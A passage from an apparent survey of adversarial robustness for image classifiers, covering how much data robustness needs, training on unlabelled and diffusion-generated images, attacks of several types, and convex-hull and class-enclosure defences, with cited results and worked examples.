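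*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a data model from Tsipras and colleagues in which many coordinates each carry a little evidence about the class. Suppose there are 10,000 such coordinates, and each is 0.03 for class A or −0.03 for class B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds them up gives class A inputs an average score of 300, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who lowers every coordinate by 0.06 reduces the score by 600, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. If the sign of each 0.06 change is random instead, the score typically moves by only about 6. A developer could therefore train on thousands of these random copies without including a harmful one, whereas a single gradient gives the harmful direction.

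The same is true of real images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus 500,000 similar ones, without any attack during training. The network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a training set that is large enough for high clean accuracy is also large enough for robustness. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

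$$x=y\,\theta^*+\text{noise},\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here d is the number of coordinates, θ* is the unknown centre of the positive class, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and c is a small constant. A typical coordinate of θ* has size 1, so in high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal.

In this model, one training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed ε of up to 1/4, a simple linear classifier reaches a robust error of 1% once the number of examples is at least a constant times ε²√d, where d is the input dimension. No method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, the same as guessing. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly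 with the square root of the dimension. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model it would need about seven times as many examples for the same ε.

The upper bound follows from the formula for linear classifiers. The weights w are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so each weight is the true value plus noise of size about σ/√n. On a new input, the average margin is about θ*·θ* = d. The noise has little effect on this margin because it is unrelated to the new input and mostly cancels. But an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the sizes of all the weights, including their noise. When noise dominates the weights, this reduction is about εdσ/√n. The attacker wins if the reduction exceeds d, which happens when n is less than about ε²σ², or c²ε²√d.

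The proof of the lower bound doesn't depend on the type of classifier. After n examples, the best guess about new positive inputs is a bell-shaped cloud around some centre z, and new negative inputs form an identical cloud around −z. With little data, every coordinate of z is small. If they are all below ε, an attacker can shift both clouds to the origin, where they coincide and no classifier can tell them apart, whichever learning algorithm produced it from those examples.

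A robust classifier exists in this model and can be learned with enough data. The result therefore concerns how much data is needed to learn a robust classifier, and it does not show that robustness and clean accuracy must conflict. It also depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every coordinate either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1 and can learn from a single example. Pixels in MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and a similar thresholding step made networks robust on MNIST with far fewer examples, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

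An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did. Both results suggest that the robust models of the time were trained on too little data.

### Unlabelled images with predicted labels

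Collecting hundreds of thousands of labelled images is expensive, but Carmon and colleagues noticed that robustness mostly requires a model to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood, which doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. They proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. The number of labels needed for decent clean accuracy is enough, provided the total number of examples is a constant factor larger than robust training would need if every example were labelled.

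Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled data.
3. Train a new model on both sets with a robust method, here TRADES.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of small web photographs from which CIFAR-10 was taken. Most images in the collection show something outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a selection network with an eleventh class for everything else, and kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten classes. The final model had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written independently at the same time, used the same collection and reported comparable results.

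Some of the predicted labels are wrong. SVHN's 531,000 extra images have true labels, so one can hide them and measure how much harm the wrong labels do. Robustness here means accuracy against PGD attacks with ε = 4/255.

| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with predicted labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
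| All 604,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Wrong labels lowered each measure by only 0.4 points. SVHN is a favourable case because the first classifier makes few errors on house numbers and the extra images are easier than the core set. On a task where that classifier is often wrong, self-training would train the robust model on those errors.

Irrelevant images are a more serious problem. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, training requires twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many examples in total. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training still helped when half of the added images were random, though less. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the added set from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but notes that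 images further down the ranking are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Adding images from a web collection can therefore stop helping long before the collection is used up.

### Generated images and transformed copies

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. It can produce as many images as the developer wants, and a class-conditional one takes the desired class as an input, so every image comes with a label. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model in an existing training method. With 50 million generated images, a large network reached 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best model without outside data reached 88.74% and 66.11%, and the best with outside data reached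 92.23% and 66.58%.

They also trained a smaller network on varying numbers of generated images, keeping the length of training fixed. "Best" below means the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 85.47% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
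| 200,000 | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images, and clean accuracy at the end of training rises by 8 points over the same range. This is good evidence that a shortage of data caused much of the overfitting and much of the shortfall in clean accuracy. After that, a hundred times as many images add less than 2 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network being too small to use all the data. A larger network supports this explanation. Trained on the same 1 million images for the same number of epochs, it reached 91.98% clean and 65.54% robust accuracy, compared with 91.12% and 63.35% for the smaller one. Accuracy on the training images also fell as their number rose, as one would expect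 if the network could no longer fit them all.

Training time was another limit. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30% and its clean accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 54.57% to 53.13%.

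Generated images can also lower accuracy by differing from real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a standard network's representations of generated and real images; lower is better. With crude images (an FID of 35.5), the model had 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. Improving the FID to 2.5 raised these to 90.96% and 62.81%, but improving it further to 1.8 added only about half a point of robust accuracy. Using images from an unconditional diffusion model, which doesn't take a class as input, lowered clean accuracy from 91.12% to 89.76%. These images were slightly worse and also needed predicted labels, so either or both could have caused the drop.

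A generator trained only on the original images learns from the same data as the classifier, which may limit what it can add. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a classifier trained with images from a generator that used only TinyImageNet reached 53.62% clean and 23.40% robust accuracy. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, the same network reached 65.19% and 31.30% after the same number of epochs. Most of the benefit in this case came from the additional real images used to train the generator.

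Transformed copies of training images have helped less. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which masks part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of transformations. Both considerably improve ordinary training but gave essentially no improvement in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested five such schemes alongside 1 million generated images, and none beat simple cropping and flipping on robust accuracy. One plausible reason is that masking or recolouring a photograph of a truck doesn't add a new truck to the training set.

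### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how robustness depends on scale. They fitted the adversarial test loss L, which mixes the loss on clean and attacked images, to a formula of this form:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

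N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training examples. A, α and β are fitted constants. B′ and E′ depend on the FID of the generated images, and E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The formula also predicted the results for two generated datasets that were not used in the fit.

According to the fit, the best earlier model, by Wang and colleagues, was too large for its computing budget and had seen too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a network less than a third of the size on more data, and it reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. So a bigger network isn't the only way past the plateau in the table above. With a larger budget and 500 million training samples, their best model reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

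When extrapolated, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. It also predicts that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. Extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude is risky, and a better training method or network design would change the constants. Still, the curve is strong evidence that simply scaling up the 2024 method won't be enough.

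To see whether the 90% limit was real, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the three made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

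The human figure and the predicted limit measure different things, so their close match is only suggestive. The people saw images that an attacker had designed to fool one particular network, and a different network would have produced different images. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so low resolution explains some of their errors. But if even a few hundred images do change class within 8/255, adversarial training with perturbations of that size has a problem too. Preliminary results from the same study indicate that attacks during training also create invalid images, whose labels no longer fit. The model would then learn from some wrong labels even if the original dataset were perfectly labelled.

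Most of this evidence comes from small images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on language models in which larger models were not consistently more robust. The approach is still rare on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models counted in *VanillaBench* use no extra training data.

### Newer uses of diffusion models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to get more from each generated image. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also use the diffusion model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while removing noise. They add a loss term to adversarial training that pushes the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. The diffusion model is not used after training,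 so the classifier runs at its usual speed. The table shows accuracy without and with the added term.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% |
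| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |

On ImageNet, the added term alone raised clean accuracy by about as much as 4 million generated images did, but the images raised robust accuracy twice as much. On CIFAR-10, the term's benefit shrinks to less than a percentage point with 50 million images. Even so, the 95.13% clean accuracy is notable because it equals that of the undefended network in Mądry and colleagues' original experiments, though the best undefended models now score close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' model still has higher robust accuracy.

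Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that a network trained on them concentrates the information needed for classification in fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues' measurements are compatible with that doubt, since quality mattered a lot when the images were crude but very little once FID fell below 2.5. Nobody has yet established why generated images help.

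Other recent work tries to use fewer images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) added 50,000 generated images and reached 89.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.12 points above a competing method under the same conditions. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 36.20%, compared with 30.98% for the competing method.

### Training against several types of attack

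Extra images add new neighbourhoods to the training set, and a developer can also enlarge the neighbourhoods by including more types of change. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways to train on several types. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of the results. Both need one attack per type of change, so training time grows in proportion to the number of types.

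The CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, or both. The model trained only on ℓ∞ changes had 71.0% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack, and the one trained only on ℓ1 changes had 66.2% against the ℓ1 attack. If a single model matched both figures, and every image vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack was also vulnerable to the ℓ1 attack, it would have 66.2% accuracy against an attacker free to choose either type. Against such an attacker, models trained on both types reached 61.1% with the "max" strategy and 59.4% with "avg", compared with 16.4% for the model trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

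In some data the conflict is unavoidable. One case is the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates, plus one strong coordinate that is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse all the weak coordinates but can hardly affect the strong one, so a model that relies on the strong coordinate is safe from this attacker. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can reverse the strong coordinate. But it can shift the sum of the weak coordinates by only 2, and that sum averages 300, so a model that relies on them is safe. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy against the two attacks on this data. They proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

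Real images are less extreme, as the 61.1% shows. The multi-attack models classified all of their attacked training images correctly, so the conflict appeared only on test images, and more data might reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

A model that resists each type of change separately may also fail when an attacker combines them. On CIFAR-10, the "max" model had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between an ℓ∞ change and a rotation with a shift. Its accuracy dropped to 56.0% when the attacker could use part of each. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proved that in a simple statistical model, no linear classifier beats trivial accuracy against such combinations.

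A milder version of the idea keeps one norm but trains on several sizes of change, including zero. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often training used clean images. Doubling their weight raised a large CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56%, but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. On a smaller network, the same change raised both accuracies, so the best weight has to be found by experiment.

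### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap between robust and ordinary models does not always shrink as the training set grows. The gap is the difference between the two models' average loss on clean inputs, and it should shrink with more data if limited data were the whole explanation for lost clean accuracy. In their main model, each coordinate of an input has average evidence μ for the correct class plus random noise, and a linear classifier faces an ℓ∞ attacker.

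When there is only one coordinate, adversarial training gives it weight only if its average evidence in the training data is greater than ε. Suppose that the true average, μ, is less than ε. In a small training set, the measured average is sometimes greater than ε by chance, and the robust model then keeps a coordinate that is useful on clean inputs. In a large training set, the measured average is close to μ, so the robust model drops the coordinate, while the ordinary model uses it more reliably. More data therefore widens the gap and cannot close it.

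If μ is greater than ε, the gap can grow before it eventually closes. With μ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 2, the theorem guarantees growth for at least the first 5 examples when ε = 0.5, and for at least the first 36 when ε = 0.99.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that the robust model's own clean loss can also rise with more data if the attacker is strong. The loss in these proofs rewards large scores as well as correct answers, so they also analysed a toy problem that counts only errors. More data always hurt there too when the permitted changes were large. But their rule for choosing between equally good boundaries happens to pick a perfect one before the model has seen any data, so training could only make the boundary worse. Raghunathan and colleagues described a related effect in linear regression, where adding correctly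 labelled, perturbed examples can raise the clean error.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, extra data has instead narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks, from about 11 points to 7. Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy by 0.4 points, to 96.4%, while their robust model's clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher than that of TRADES. The theorems may still apply at larger ε, where an attacker can reverse more of the evidence that ordinary models use.

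## Confining each class to the region of its training data

A developer can limit how far each class extends beyond its training examples, instead of adding more examples to fill blind spots. If a filter accepted an email as legitimate only when it resembled known legitimate mail, a spammer could no longer get a message through just by making it unusual.

Many methods for confining a class to a region involve convex hulls, but "convex-hull constraint" is not the name of one standard algorithm. Support vector machines use hulls to place a boundary between two classes, though a linear support vector machine doesn't confine either class. Class enclosure rejects inputs that are too far from the training data. Other models force one class to occupy a convex region. These methods protect against different things.

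### Testing whether a point is in the hull

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The convex hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ is the smallest convex region that contains them, and it consists of all their weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{conv}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i x_i:\ \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1\Big\}$$

The hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside because weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 produce it. The point (3, 3) would need a weight of 3/4 on both the second and third points. The weights must sum to 1, so the first point would need a weight of −0.5. Negative weights are not allowed, so (3, 3) is outside.

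To test a new point z, a computer looks for weights that meet these conditions and produce z. The conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, will either find such weights or prove that there are none. If there are none, z is outside the hull, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, and some flat surface separates it from all the training points. For (3, 3), the line x + y = 5 is such a surface, because the point's coordinates add up to 6 and those of each of the three training points add up to at most 4.

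This test doesn't need a description of the hull's surface, whose number of faces grows exponentially with the dimension. Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk, in *DeepHull*, found exact hulls prohibitively slow to compute beyond nine dimensions. Finding the closest point of a hull to a given point is much easier. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, did this for CIFAR-10 test images, which have 3,072 dimensions, using all 50,000 training images.

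### Support vector machines and shrunken hulls

A hard-margin support vector machine requires every training point to be on the correct side of a flat boundary, and maximises the distance from that boundary to the nearest points. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) and *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* both show that this is the same as finding the closest points of the convex hulls of the two classes and placing the boundary midway between them.

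Suppose the triangle's corners are the training points of class A, and class B has (5, 5), (7, 5) and (5, 7). The closest points of the two hulls are (2, 2) and (5, 5), so the boundary is the line x + y = 7. The classifier assigns both (3, 3) and (−1000, −1000) to class A, although they are outside that class's hull. The hulls determine where the boundary goes, but each class still extends without limit on its own side, including into the blind spots.

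Here, hulls are more useful against poisoning. If an attacker adds (6, 6) to the training data with the label A, the two hulls overlap and no line can separate them. The usual remedy is to cap the weight of every point, which shrinks both hulls. With a cap of 1/2, the poisoned point extends class A's hull only to the line x + y = 8, and class B's hull shrinks back to x + y = 11. A boundary midway between them, x + y = 9.5, classifies all six genuine points correctly and misclassifies the poisoned one.

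*SVM via Saddle Point Optimization* (2017) describes the cap as compressing the hulls until a linear boundary can separate them. Bennett and Bredensteiner proved that, with suitable settings, using these reduced hulls is equivalent to training the standard support vector machine that tolerates some errors. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) proves a similar equivalence, but for running networks on encrypted data rather than resisting attacks.

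The cap limits a point's influence but doesn't eliminate it. With the same cap and no poisoned point, the boundary would have been x + y = 7.5. The influence also depends on how far away the point is. If the attacker had used (100, 100), the reduced hulls would still overlap. Even the smallest possible cap, which shrinks each hull to the average of its class, wouldn't help, because the average of class A would be (26, 26), on the far side of class B. Pixels can't take such extreme values because their range is fixed, but some other kinds of data can.

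### Why new images fall outside the hull

The strictest rule would accept an input into a class only if it lay inside the convex hull of that class's training data. On images, this would reject almost every input. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its dataset's full training set, which contains the hulls of all the classes.

One reason is that a point in a high-dimensional space can fall outside the hull in many directions. The hull fits within the box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value in each coordinate. Suppose a class has 5,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and its 3,072 coordinates vary independently. A new example has only a 2 in 5,001 chance of falling outside the training range in any one coordinate, but a 71% chance of doing so in at least one. This figure is only illustrative, because neighbouring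 pixels in real images are similar, but the hull is also much smaller than the box because it cuts off the corners. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the hull has no thickness in some directions, and a new point almost never falls in it.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point is almost certainly outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that the volume of a high-dimensional object is concentrated near its surface. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, 99.996% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius.

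Images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of pixel space, but Balestriero and colleagues showed with simulated data that this doesn't prevent the problem if that part is curved. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it winds through 100 dimensions, its hull has 100 dimensions. They also tested random selections of the 512 features inside a trained image network. With 10 features, 92% of CIFAR-10 test images were inside the hull of the training set. With 20 features the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero.

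The images that Yousefzadeh tested were not extremely far outside the hull. On CIFAR-10, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, the farthest was about 3,500 from the hull in ℓ2 distance. That is less than the average distance between two training images, which is 4,838, and the hull is 13,621 across at its widest. Distances to the hulls of individual classes can also help predict an image's label. In earlier work that Yousefzadeh cites, these distances alone correctly predicted the labels of over 98.5% of MNIST test images, after each image had been reduced to 100 numbers.

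A usable enclosure therefore has to accept inputs within some distance of the training data, but in pixel space there may be no good choice of distance. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8, the usual ℓ∞ limit, moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 443, so it can end up at most 443 farther from the hull. A threshold of 3,500, which accepts all the ordinary test images, would also accept every attacked image whose original was within about 3,050 of the hull.

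Developers can also replace the hull with a looser model of the class. Cevikalp and Triggs (2009) tried affine hulls, which allow negative weights as long as the weights add up to 1. Linear classifiers built from such models sometimes beat support vector machines when there were many dimensions and few examples. But the affine hull of the triangle's corners is the whole plane, so it now includes (3, 3) and doesn't confine the class at all.

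### Rejecting inputs far from the training data

Biggio and colleagues suggested class enclosure in 2013 after attacking a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 as a 7 even though it barely resembled one, because the image only had to stop looking like a 3. An attacker can escape a boundary around the malicious class in any direction, but getting inside a boundary around the legitimate class requires imitating legitimate inputs. This may be impossible for a PDF file that must still contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expected a tighter enclosure to raise more false alarms, but they did not test the idea.

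Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tested a version of it on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects that people show it. A network trained on ImageNet turns each camera image into 4,096 features. A nonlinear support vector machine then computes a score for each known object k:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i w_{k,i}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}+b_k$$

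Here x and the training examples xᵢ are lists of features. The weight w is positive for examples of object k and negative for examples of other objects, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. With γ = 1, an example at distance 1 contributes 37% of its weight, and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.01%. Far from all the training data, the sum is nearly zero, so each score is close to its constant b. If b is negative for every object, all the scores are negative. An ordinary classifier would still choose the object with the highest score, but Melis and colleagues' version rejects the input if no score is positive, and the robot can then ask a person what the object is.

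Melis and colleagues altered images of 28 objects by increasing amounts, and also tested a smaller set of seven. In most cases, accuracy fell more gradually with the rejection rule than without it, and for small changes it even rose. They think it rose because slight alterations were enough to move images far from the training data, where the rule rejected them. Larger changes moved the images into regions full of examples of another object, where the rule didn't help.

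They then made the threshold stricter, so that each object's classifier missed an extra 5% of its own examples. This improved security significantly, but the system also misclassified more unaltered images. Such errors are hard to avoid because ordinary examples vary, and a tighter boundary excludes the unusual ones first. Biggio and Roli suggest that retraining on attack examples can cause similar errors, since it too may draw the boundary more tightly around the training classes.

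The weak point of the iCub system was the sensitivity of its features to adversarial changes, which a rejection rule cannot fix. A random change of size 10 to an image's pixels moved its features by 0.022 on average, but an adversarial change of the same size moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

An attack may also bring an image closer to the training data. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, examined the 64 features in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. All the test images were outside the convex hull of the training data there too, but 78.3% were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary. Standard attacks moved images towards the hull. One test image was 0.845 from the hull before the attack and 0.640 afterwards, so a rule based on this distance would have been more likely to accept the attacked version than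 the original.

This hull covered all ten classes together, so moving towards it could mean moving towards examples of the wrong class. A separate hull for each class might catch some of these images, but not those that end up among another class's examples. Yousefzadeh instead suggests flagging images that are very close to the decision boundary, because the attacked image was only 0.0001 from it. This should work against attacks that stop as soon as they cross the boundary, but an attacker can move the image further past it. Biggio and Roli note that several defences against minimal changes failed against attacks that aimed for high confidence.

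### Training on a background class

A background class is an extra label for the space outside the ordinary classes. The developer generates points in that space and trains the classifier to recognise them as background, so that the classifier doesn't have to label an unfamiliar input as a cat or a truck.

Background points constrain the classifier more if they are just outside the region of real data. A random point in an image space is almost always visual static, and a classifier can learn to tell static from photographs without drawing a boundary near the photographs.

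DeepHull, the method that Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk developed for approximating hulls, places its points this way. It trains a network f to give negative scores to real data and positive scores to generated points. The network's design ensures that the region with negative scores is a convex polytope, which is a convex region with flat faces. The main part of its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\big(1-\sigma(f(x))\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\sigma(f(z))$$

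where x is a real data point, z is a generated point, and σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. The first term penalises the network for leaving out real data, and the second for letting in generated points. A second network produces the generated points and learns to place them where f will accept them. They therefore gather around the current boundary and push it inwards until it fits the data.

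The weight λ controls how tight the fit is. If λ is too large, the region leaves out real points, the same problem Melis and colleagues found with a stricter threshold. The fit also gets worse as dimensions are added. On 100,000 random points in three dimensions, 92% of the learned region was inside the true hull, and it covered 92% of that hull. In seven dimensions, both figures were about 78%. DeepHull was a geometry project and did not test attacks on a classifier.

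### Forcing one class to be convex

A convex polytope machine encloses one class in a region with flat faces. It computes several linear scores and assigns an input to the enclosed class only if none of them is positive, so its overall score is the largest of them:

$$g(x)=\max_k\,(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

The triangle's linear scores are −x, −y and x + y − 4. The point (1, 1) has an overall score of −1 and is inside, while (3, 3) has an overall score of 2 and is outside.

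The function g is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points, so the region where the score is zero or less is also convex. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) replaced the maximum of linear scores with a deep network that is convex because each layer combines the results of the previous one using only non-negative weights. Certified training with convex bounds, by contrast, bounds the outputs of an ordinary network and doesn't require any class's region to be convex.

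Pfrommer and colleagues had spam and malware filters in mind, where attackers want only one kind of error, such as spam passing as legitimate mail. The legitimate class therefore gets the convex region, and the network certifies the inputs outside it, which it has flagged as malicious.

The certificate works because a convex function never falls below its tangent. After a change δ, the score is at least g(x) minus the size of δ times the dual norm of the gradient. The answer cannot change while that quantity is positive, so the network is certain to give the same answer for all changes smaller than

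$$r(x)=\frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}$$

φ is an optional fixed transformation of the input, L is an upper bound on how much φ can stretch distances, and the star marks the dual norm, as in the formula for linear classifiers. At (3, 3), the triangle's score is 2 and its gradient is (1, 1). Without φ, the radius is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2/2 = 1 in ℓ∞. Both equal the true distance to the triangle, whose closest point is (2, 2). With a curved boundary, the true distance can be greater than the radius. The formula gives no guarantee for inputs inside the convex region, because the tangent limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise.

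The table compares the clean accuracy of feature-convex networks with that of the other certified methods in the study.

| Task | Feature-convex network | Other certified methods |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 99.0% | 98.4–100% |
| Malimg, one malware family | 97.9% | 97.7–98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts and T-shirts | 83.1% | 79.4–87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 68.0% | 61.6–76.1% |

The network loses little accuracy on the easy tasks. On cats and dogs, where guessing would score 50%, it is 8.1 points behind the most accurate alternative. The alternatives are also defended models, so the table understates how much accuracy the network loses compared with an ordinary, undefended one.

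Under ℓ1 attacks, the certified radii were similar to or larger than those of the other methods on all four tasks, and under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks they were comparable. Computing each radius took two or three thousandths of a second, while randomised smoothing, a rival method that classifies many noisy copies of each input, took between 2 and 115 seconds. On Malimg, the radii were about 100 times those of smoothing. Each pixel in Malimg represents one byte of a program, so an ℓ1 radius of 100 would mean that an attacker could rewrite any 100 bytes without escaping detection. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes, so the practical protection is probably small.

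The developer can make the radii larger by shifting the threshold, but the network then flags more legitimate inputs. In the extreme case, it flags everything, so the radii are infinite but no legitimate input gets through.

Real classes are often not convex. If a convex region contains a photograph of a cat on the left and another of a cat on the right, it must also contain their average, a faint double exposure of two cats. When the data has few dimensions, this can make two classes impossible to separate. For example, if one class forms a ring around another, any convex region that contains the ring also contains the class in the middle.

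Such conflicts are rarer in high dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set was a weighted average of the dog images, or vice versa, so some convex network could classify all those training images correctly. But the convex network they trained without φ classified only 73.4% of them correctly, and they left reaching 100% as an open problem. For their main cats-and-dogs model, they used a φ that also records how far each pixel value is from the average, so the region no longer has to be convex in pixel space.

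A convex region can separate the cat and dog training images, but this doesn't show that cats and dogs naturally form convex regions. Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that a convex region can separate two sets of random points whenever there are at least as many dimensions as points. A convex region that fits the training data may therefore do poorly on new images.

### Evading a convex region with queries

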